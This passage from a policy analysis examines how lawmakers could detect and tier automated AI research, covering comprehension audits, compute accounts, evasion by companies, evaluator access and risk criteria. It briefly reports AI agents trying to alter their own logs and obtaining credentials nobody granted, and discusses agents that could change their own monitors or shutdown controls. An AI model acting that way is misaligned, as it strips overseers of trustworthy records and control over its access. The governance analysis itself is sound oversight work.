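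4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, based on what the team understood when it approved the work.

For each important aspect of the work, someone on the team must be able to answer an inspector's questions, though no one person has to know everything. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process the team followed, and it must know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers generally can't do that yet.

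After a failure, the company must pause the release, including internal release, of anything that depends on the contribution until the team fills the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems. Individuals face no discipline for a poor result, which should make them more willing to admit what they don't know.

Auditors can check a random sample of contributions because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. If a share f of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits if f is 25% and 90 if f is 5%.

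Finding a failure is much easier than measuring how common failures are. If 3 of 22 audits fail, the observed rate is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 35%. A law that moved companies into a stricter tier at a 10% failure rate would need far more audits, or it would often put companies in the wrong tier.

No developer has tried these audits. The paper's data come instead from code reviews in public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half or more. Human reviewers looked at fewer than 30% of changes from accounts that automatically submit large volumes of code, compared with about 80% of other changes with no detectable AI involvement.

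These figures suggest people are paying less attention to each line. They don't prove people understand less, since reviewers may have little to say about clean or routine code. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well. This result supports the worry behind the audits, but it doesn't show that an audit could detect the problem.

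A pilot would take about three months and 22 audits, using roughly 1,000 auditor hours and 150 staff hours. Separate auditors would have to agree on at least 90% of their ratings. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the questions were too easy. Auditors could partly solve this by also questioning people who had no part in the work. If those people passed, the questions would be too easy.

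A company whose staff understood everything would pass these audits even if its research were moving five times as fast as before.

### Accounting for computing

Compute accounts show how much work agents do, and they are harder to fake than a description of who is in charge. A company with 100,000 chips, for example, would have to explain how it used all 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days.

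| Use | Reported chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 30 million |
| Experiments | 80 million |
| Research agents | 20 million |
| Customers | 70 million |
| Idle time and repairs | 16 million |

An inspector could check the total against purchase records and electricity bills, and each use against the software that assigns jobs to chips. Customer payments provide another check. If those payments seem to account for only 50 million chip-hours, another 20 million are unexplained, which is enough to double the work of the research agents.

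The gap may have an innocent explanation. The company might serve many people for free, or the inspector might have underestimated how much computing each request takes. If each request took 40% more computing than the inspector estimated, the whole gap would disappear. The inspector would therefore need technical details of how the company runs its models, and the company guards those details closely.

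Like compute thresholds, these accounts don't show who directs the work, so they are most useful for telling an inspector which projects to examine.

Bodkin and colleagues concede that a secret project could escape their audits, but argue that developers already track who uses large amounts of computing. A large project should therefore leave traces inside the company. Small experiments, or work on chips the company rents under another name, are less likely to do so.

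### Checking a data centre from a distance

Countries that signed an agreement might not let foreign inspectors read their companies' records. They could still estimate roughly how large one another's data centres are from satellite images, power consumption and chip sales. For example, if each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 chips. At the training speeds assumed earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 41 days.

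That calculation shows the site's capacity, but an inspector would need measurements from inside to learn how the chips are being used. A large pretraining run synchronizes thousands of chips and moves huge amounts of data between them, while answering requests usually involves many smaller groups of chips working separately. Sensors on the power supply and the internal network might distinguish the two, although reinforcement learning would make this harder because models spend much of that training producing answers.

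Inference for customers is much harder to distinguish from inference for research agents. The same model may run on the same chips and perform the same kind of calculation whether it is fixing a bank's software or designing an experiment for its successor. An inspector can't use a power meter to tell these two uses apart when they differ only in purpose.

Traffic in and out of the site is an unreliable sign of a crossing. Customers' answers have to leave the building, while research agents' work can stay inside, but a company could easily send out meaningless data to imitate customers. A million fragments of text a second, at about four bytes each, amount to only 32 megabits a second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry. The pattern of busy and quiet hours is also unreliable, because customers leave agents running overnight too.

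Checking data centres only from outside would give the countries in an international agreement little reason to trust each other. Suppose two countries each have a million chips and promise to use no more than 20% of them for research agents. If one secretly uses 40%, its data centres may look the same from outside. A country whose AI products were selling well could also be wrongly suspected of breaking the agreement.

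The agreement could limit all large-scale computing, whatever its purpose. Inspectors could check this limit most easily, but it would also restrict ordinary services. The agreement could instead limit only large training runs, as some draft treaties mainly do, and rely on other evidence to find forbidden research. Or it could let inspectors inside to examine a random sample of jobs. That would distinguish customers from research agents far better, but it would expose customers' private data and developers' trade secrets, possibly to a rival government. Equipment that could confirm a job's purpose without revealing its content would help, if both countries trusted whoever built it.

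### How companies could evade the rule

A company could divide its work among subsidiaries so that no single one appeared to have automated its research. One might run the research agents, another train the models and a third serve customers. A law can count affiliates together, as California's does for revenue, but an independent partner is harder to cover. The partner could license the developer's model, run agents on it and sell the training methods they discover back to the developer.

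A company could also relabel research as product work, and this could start without any deception. A team improving a coding product might record its work as product development, then discover a method that the company uses to train its next model.

For both tactics, an inspector could start with the finished model and trace where each important part of its code, data and training recipe came from. The name of the original project would then matter much less. The inspector would need a record of where everything in a large training run came from, including anything bought from another company. Ideas would still be hard to trace, because a scientist might read an agent's report and later propose its main idea as their own.

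The third tactic is nominal human approval, and inspectors can detect the crudest cases from records. Someone who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, and someone who never rejects anything may not be reviewing at all. But a fast approval may be reasonable for a small change, and once staff know that inspectors measure review time, they can leave the page open longer.

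Approval can also be nominal when people act in good faith. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also note that AI can "lead" a task on Epoch AI's scale even if the person supervising it doesn't understand the output.

The National Law Review suggests borrowing a rule from finance, where brokers must name the people who supervise their automated systems. An AI developer would name a senior person with the authority to pause a system and enough knowledge to decide when. An inspector would then know whom to question, and a comprehension audit could test whether that person's team understood what it had approved.

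### The access promised and the access needed

| Evidence | Access it needs | What developers had promised or given by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Broad access, close to an employee's, with freedom to choose what to examine | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-level access; OpenAI's first agreements are much narrower |
| Records of changes | Complete logs and agent transcripts that nobody can alter | Source code and documentation at OpenAI, where an agreed assessment needs them |
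| Comprehension audits | Short-notice meetings with the responsible staff | Neither company's pledge includes testing what staff understand |
| Compute accounts | Chip, power and job records for all sites and affiliates | Some compute and spending data at Anthropic, for METR's autumn study |
| Incident investigations | The models, full transcripts and staff interviews | Transcripts from one week of the Hugging Face incident, and conversations with staff |
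| Staff disclosures | A protected route to a regulator | Agreed conversations with staff at OpenAI, with limits on what evaluators can publish |
| Remote checks | Site data, and probably sensors inside data centres | Outside the scope of these voluntary pledges |

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to providing the access these methods need. Besides the METR study, Anthropic says it is giving a METR team "employee-like access" and is in early talks with several other organisations. OpenAI's limits on staff conversations make nominal approval particularly hard to detect. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

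Evaluators also have to negotiate for access. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they needed to, given Altman's public promise. A company can use such negotiations to exclude the most revealing projects from the evaluation, and it can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient.

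A law could give inspectors the right to choose what they examine, including at short notice, and require the company to keep the records they need. It would also have to settle who pays for inspections. Anthropic is funding Faculty's work directly, while the nonprofits it is talking to would use their own money. Developers could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the evaluators and rotate them between companies. Evaluators would then depend less on the companies they assess, although the regulator would still have to find enough skilled people who didn't already work for one of them.

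## Which risk criteria could separate the tiers

An inspector who can examine a developer's logs, computing and staff still needs to know which findings should put a research project in the tier with stricter duties, so lawmakers have to choose those criteria in advance. Much of experts' work on risk tiers for AI in general also applies here, although most of it dates from before AI agents could do much research.

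### Design principles for tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss what a good system of tiers would look like. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It defines each tier by the harm expected from the systems in it, and recommends that the rules state in advance what a company must do at each level.

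Where possible, they would use numbers, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. In one of their examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance might not. They concede that numbers work poorly for loss of control because the possible outcomes vary so much. For risks like that, they would write out a set of harmful scenarios. A system would enter the top tier if a whole scenario came true and a lower tier if part of it did. Under this approach, the attempts by OpenAI's agents to alter their own logs in July 2026 could count as part of a loss-of-control scenario, even though nobody could put a probability on the full scenario.

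Caputo and colleagues would classify a system repeatedly, from before pretraining until after release. They say an unchanged model may need to be reclassified because new software around it can make it more capable, or because the threats around it can grow. Automated research adds a third reason. A company might let an old model edit training code, which would make the model's role riskier without changing its test scores.

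They also recommend safety buffers, so that measurement errors do not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements are worse and risks are more severe. With a buffer, a tier that began at 2x would include Anthropic, because METR's measurements don't rule out a faster pace. Anthropic could leave the tier by producing better measurements that did rule it out, so the buffer would give companies a reason to keep good records.

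A regulator could attach duties to a tier by setting an acceptable level of risk and letting each company choose the cheapest safeguards that achieve it, or by requiring particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues see advantages in both, but think fixed requirements may be better while the science is immature. This applies to automated research, since nobody can yet quantify how much an extra reviewer or a stricter log reduces the risk.

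The experts at Oxford thought the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) similarly object that AI companies have set most existing thresholds themselves. An American proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give the job to federal agencies. Within six months, they would publish a common scale of AI hazards modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

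### What 166 experts agreed on

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested how widely experts share such views. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Most invitations went to the OECD's AI expert network, and the rest to AI researchers outside it.

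Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be enforceable (1.46) and open to frequent updates (1.47). They strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving this to governments alone (−0.42). They agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

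Respondents from the private sector disagreed most with the others about whether any thresholds should use training compute. They were slightly against using it even to pick out systems for closer examination (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). The gap was similar over whether a company that passes a capability threshold should notify an independent public body. Both groups agreed that it should, but the private sector did so much less firmly (0.50 against 1.33). A law that starts with notification might therefore meet more resistance from industry than the overall averages suggest.

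The survey is less helpful on timing because its statements did not mention the start of internal use, when a model can begin to influence its successor. Respondents strongly supported checks before a model's deployment (1.46), moderately supported checks during training (0.83) and were close to neutral about checks before training (0.46). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, so the survey may have made thresholds seem more popular than they are.

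### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) did ask that question in a later interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up the other risks and leave less time to respond.

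The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. The researchers disagreed on whether to draw red lines for automated research, and even supporters saw three problems with them.

The first problem was how to specify the line. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear. A benchmark threshold is easy to enforce, but a model can cross it without being dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody knows how to measure it. The second problem was enforcement. One researcher at a frontier developer expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others feared it would require unjustifiable surveillance.

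The third problem was timing, since a line drawn too early could hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be no use when it was needed. One researcher at a frontier developer thought AI might reach an early threshold without much happening, which would make the threshold look "pretty silly". A former employee of a frontier developer made the best case for simple rules, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Companies can't easily argue their way around a simple rule, even though it will make mistakes.

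Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Field and colleagues write that almost all the participants favoured such measures, though only five clearly said they preferred them to fixed thresholds. The true number may be higher, because participants were often not asked to compare the two.

These views do not represent the whole field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview and the sample was not random. The interviews are also more than a year old, and several of the milestones participants named have since passed. But the interviews help to explain why survey respondents strongly agreed that a company should pause development after crossing a red line (1.27). People can agree on that response more easily than on where to put the line.

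### Six criteria

If every precise measure misses part of the danger, a regulator could use several. Six are useful for automated research: the autonomy of the research loop, the capability of the research model, the computing power it controls, its access to training systems and safeguards, how well people understand the changes it makes, and how fast development moves relative to testing.

Autonomy depends on who makes four decisions: which question to study, how to test it, what the results mean, and whether a new model is good enough to replace the old one. The National Law Review recommends scaling oversight to a system's autonomy. The choice of question is a natural dividing point, because 15 of the 25 interviewees separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder for AI. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) suggests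 another dividing point, full automation, which he describes as the phase in which results improve when a company removes human oversight. From then on, each human decision slows the company's progress, so it has a commercial reason to drop any that the law doesn't require.

But a fully autonomous loop may be harmless if the model in it is weak, so the research model's capability matters too. Evaluators could measure it with time horizons, or by giving the model unpublished research questions. One interviewee suggested looking for the point where a model can reliably judge its own answers, since it can then improve without waiting for people to grade them. Evaluators would have to test the model with the best tools the company's own agents have, because a model often does much better with them.

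The computing that an agent controls limits how much damage or progress it can cause. The relevant figure is how much computing the agent can assign to experiments without asking anyone, which may be far more than it takes to run the agent. The Mail & Guardian opinion article *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) proposes controlled access to computing for models that approach dangerous thresholds. A rule would need to limit the total computing used as well as the amount for each experiment. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, an experiment of 10^22 operations takes about 7,000 chip-hours, or 100 chips for three days, and a thousand such experiments would use as much computing as a training run at the EU's threshold.

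One possible criterion is access, meaning what an agent can change. Turing Post distinguishes agents that improve their own workflow, such as their prompts, tools and memory, from systems that improve the process of building models, including its data, training methods and evaluation. A regulator could divide the second group into agents that propose changes for a person to apply, agents that apply changes themselves, and agents that can alter the tests or monitors used to evaluate them.

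The last kind of access is the most dangerous. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), law professor Jonathan Zittrain points out that someone has to define what counts as a "better" model. If each AI can refine that definition for the next, models a few generations later may be quite different from what anyone intended. An inspector can check an agent's permissions in the company's systems more easily than most of the other criteria. However, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials nobody had given them, so the inspector also has to consider what an agent could reach by breaking the rules.

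A criterion based on human understanding should test whether staff understand the changes they approve, as comprehension audits do. An interviewee at a frontier developer said a major milestone would come when people can't understand how a model works at all. In many respects they can't now, so a tier based on that milestone would include every large model.

A regulator could measure speed by dividing the time needed to test a model by the time between models. Suppose the required tests take one team 12 weeks. If the company builds a new research model every 16 weeks, the ratio is 0.75 and the team can finish testing each model before the next one arrives. If the company builds one every 6 weeks, the ratio is 2, and after a year the team will have tested about four of nearly nine models.

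Calculating this ratio doesn't require a baseline year or an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused. The ratio would also fall if the company hired more testers, which gives the company a useful incentive. But the company could also lower it by testing less thoroughly, so the regulator would have to specify the tests.

### Classifying a model or an arrangement

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, presents one of the most complete tier schemes so far in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The scheme assigns systems to tiers by how many of three properties they have to a high degree. Autonomy means performing many-step tasks or complex actions without significant human oversight. Generality means having a wide range of abilities, including ones that nobody deliberately trained. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks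 the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approval of an assessment that puts a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
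| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill switch that no one can remove |
| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 operations a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2 because it was general and intelligent. Agents that now work alone for days are also highly autonomous, so they would probably fall into Tier 3. Their developers would then need a mathematical proof that the system is controllable, which the institute says may soon be possible. Until it is, Tier 3 would work much like a ban. The institute also expects AI systems to write the code and proofs that would satisfy the rule, so its plan relies on AI that helps to build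 AI.

The limit on operations per second is unusual because it covers inference compute. At the efficiency assumed earlier, about 250,000 chips would reach it. If the limit applies to all copies of a model combined, it would restrict a very large group of research agents, but it could also prohibit a chatbot because it has many users.

These tiers describe the system regardless of how the developer uses it, so a model stays in the same tier whether it fixes an engineer's code or designs its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, starts instead from the expectation that RSI will develop through many compounding improvements in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents, with no single breakthrough. Krystal Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first post in a series from that project, asks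 how to tell routine development from RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

Configurations are a better unit than models for separating the tiers, because a company can change an agent's permissions, computing power or reviewers without training a new model. A company could also reduce its duties by choosing a safer configuration. But configurations are harder to regulate, because a company may have hundreds of them and change them every week, whereas it has only a few frontier models.

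A regulator that looks at configurations must decide how to combine the criteria. Adding up scores is simple but can produce odd results. Suppose each of the six criteria gets a score from 0 to 3. A coding assistant built on an excellent model, at a company that releases models quickly, might score 3 for capability, 3 for speed and 0 for everything else. A mediocre agent that can switch off its own monitor might score 3 for access, 1 for autonomy and 1 for capability. The assistant's total is 6 and the agent's is 5, so the assistant would face the stricter duties.

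It would make more sense to base the tier on autonomy and access, since these create the danger of losing control, and then adjust it using the other criteria. A company also decides on permissions and approval steps in advance, so it would usually know its tier before starting work.

### Six cases under the main proposals

The main proposals give different answers for six kinds of work, listed here roughly in order of autonomy:

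1. **A coding assistant** writes and corrects code at an engineer's request.
2. **An automated search over training settings** tries many values for things like the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training adjusts a model. A simple program can do this without a language model.
3. **Training on an earlier model's outputs** uses that model's answers or grades as data for the next one.
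4. **Agents run multi-day experiments on questions that people set.** In the Anthropic experiment on supervising stronger models, nine copies of Claude worked for five days, according to @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026).
5. **Agents choose the questions, while people approve each successor.**
6. **A closed loop** has no effective human decision.

The table assumes that a large developer uses its newest frontier model, except in the second and third cases. It relies on Representative Khanna's public descriptions of his ban because he has not published a text.

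| Case | Future of Life Institute | OpenAI's self-improvement levels | Amodei's waiting period | Khanna's ban | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Tier 3, if it can also work alone | High, if it is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher | Wait before it works on a successor | Allowed | No compulsory report |
| Automated search | Tier 0 or 1 for a simple program | None | None | Probably allowed | No compulsory report |
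| Training on earlier outputs | Depends on the new model | None from this alone | None, if the earlier model has completed its wait | Probably allowed | No compulsory report |
| Multi-day experiments | Tier 3 | Probably High | Wait, then allowed | Unclear | Report on oversight and failures |
| Agents choose questions | Tier 3 | Critical, if they are superhuman or make progress five times as fast | Wait, then allowed | Unclear | Report on oversight and failures |
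| Closed loop | Tier 3, or Tier 4 above the computing limits | Critical, though a slow loop might show neither sign | The wait is meant to prevent it | Banned | Report on oversight and failures |

The proposals treat the coding assistant differently because some classify the model and others classify the work. The Future of Life Institute's scheme would treat a capable assistant as strictly as a closed loop, while Khanna's ban would not cover it. If the assistant ran on a new and significantly more capable model, Amodei's rule would delay the assistant's work on a successor and then allow it.

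Agents that choose their own questions are the hardest case. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for giving the state power to cap the development and use of RSI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes RSI in the recommendations as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a person approved the finished successor, a developer could argue that this was human input and the cap didn't apply. The same work would probably count as RSI under Representative Casar's phrase, AI that develops new AI "instead of humans".

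A 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce, is stricter than California's description. It would rule out any AI that can replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building a new system that is at least as capable. Staff who only approved a successor would meet the approval condition but perhaps not the assistance condition. The statement also limits what a system can do, so a model that could build its successor alone would violate it even if the developer never let the model try.

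The proposals come closest to agreement on the closed loop, which no company is known to have built. @IT notes that even in the five-day experiment, the agents did not redesign a frontier model's architecture, its training objective or the whole training system. A law based only on what the proposals agree on would therefore leave all current research in the ordinary tier.

### How duties could rise

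The scheme below is a hypothetical example. It applies only to developers of frontier models, and only when the AI doing the work reaches a minimum score on tests of research ability. This excludes a student's chatbot and the small language model that Conitzer had a commercial system train.

| Level | What puts work here | Duty | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AI helps with tasks that staff set and check | Existing law only | Coding assistant |
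| Records | AI shapes a frontier model's training, and people check only samples | Record what the AI contributed, who approved it and which model received it | AI-run search over training settings; training on earlier outputs |
| Notice | Agents work for more than a day between human reviews and control over 1% of the company's experimental computing | Tell the regulator before starting, and when the agents' permissions change | Multi-day experiments |
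| Assessment | Agents choose the questions, or can change training code or tests without prior approval | An independent assessor examines the model, its permissions and the staff's understanding before internal use | Agents choose questions |
| Licence or ban | No effective human decision, or agents can change their own monitors or shutdown controls | Forbidden without a licence, or altogether | Closed loop |

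Work would also move up one level if staff failed a comprehension audit or if new models arrived faster than testers could finish the required tests. A company could therefore lose the lighter treatment without any change to its agents, and could regain it by training its staff or slowing development.

Anthropic would probably only have had to keep records of its work with nine agents, because people set the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents are unlikely to have used as much as 1% of the company's experimental computing. If thousands of agents did the same kind of work on pretraining methods, the company would have to give notice. If those agents could also rewrite the scoring rules, the company would need an assessment before the work began.

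The assessment comes before internal use because one tied to public release could come too late, or never. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected developers to keep AI-research models internal, and only four expected a public release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models. California may soon have people who could carry out the assessment. Random Lengths News reports that Newsom has signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. The experts in the 2024 survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to companies (0.79) for checking whether a system had passed a threshold.

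The numbers in this scheme are guesses, and companies could work around them. A manager could glance at the agents' work every 23 hours to avoid giving notice, or divide a project so that each part stayed below 1% of the computing. The law could count related projects together and require the reviewer to be able to explain the results, but that would bring back some of the judgement the numbers were supposed to replace.

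A licence requirement would amount to a ban if nobody could make a convincing safety case for a closed loop. A legislature that expected this could ban closed loops outright, but it would have to pass a new law to allow them if the evidence improved.

### The cost of being early or late

How early the line should come depends partly on what it triggers. Suppose a duty costs C, the harm it guards against would cost M, the duty would prevent a fraction e of that harm, and the chance of the harm is p. The duty is worth its cost when:

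p × e × M > C

The smallest financial loss that counts as a catastrophe under California's law is $1 billion. A $2 million assessment that would prevent half of such a loss is worth doing if the chance of the disaster is above 0.4%. A $5 billion halt would be worth it only if the chance were above 10%, even if it prevented half of a $100 billion loss. Cheap duties can therefore start on weak evidence, while expensive ones need strong evidence or a much larger possible harm.

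People disagree about where to draw the line largely because they put different values on p and M. For someone who thinks automated research could end in human extinction, M is so large that even a small p justifies an early halt. Someone who expects the gains to level off sees mostly the burden of a halt. The formula can't settle this dispute because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, the severity of loss of control is hard to estimate. It is more useful for the lower levels, where the duties are light enough to be justified on either view.

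False alarms matter more when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 research projects are dangerous. An early line catches nine of them and 5% of the rest, which is about 50 ordinary projects, so about 15% of the projects it catches are dangerous. A later line might catch six dangerous projects and 10 ordinary ones. If projects that cross the line must keep records, the early line is clearly better, because the regulator can see three more dangerous projects and the 50 ordinary teams only have some extra paperwork. But a ban at the early line would stop 50 useful projects, some of which might be safety research.

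Drawing the line early can also weaken the incentive to be careful. If companies had the same duties whether they used a coding assistant or ran a closed loop, they would gain no legal advantage by keeping people in charge.

Drawing the line too late does a different kind of harm, because the effects of automated research pass from one model to the next. The National Law Review reports one developer's warning that misalignment in current models could compound with each generation and become harder to understand. If a company builds a new research model every two months and the rule takes effect eight months too late, four generations may have inherited the problem. Stopping the newest model would not remove the problem, so the company might have to return to the last model it trusted and repeat the work since then. It would resist more strongly the further back it had to go.

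Supporters of a ban argue that drawing the line too early is easier to correct than drawing it too late, and that is especially true of a light duty such as giving notice and keeping records. After a year of notices, a regulator could exempt the kinds of experiment that had caused no trouble, much as it might approve coding assistants as a class. Without notices or records, it would have little evidence for moving the line in either direction and could not reconstruct which agents had shaped which models.
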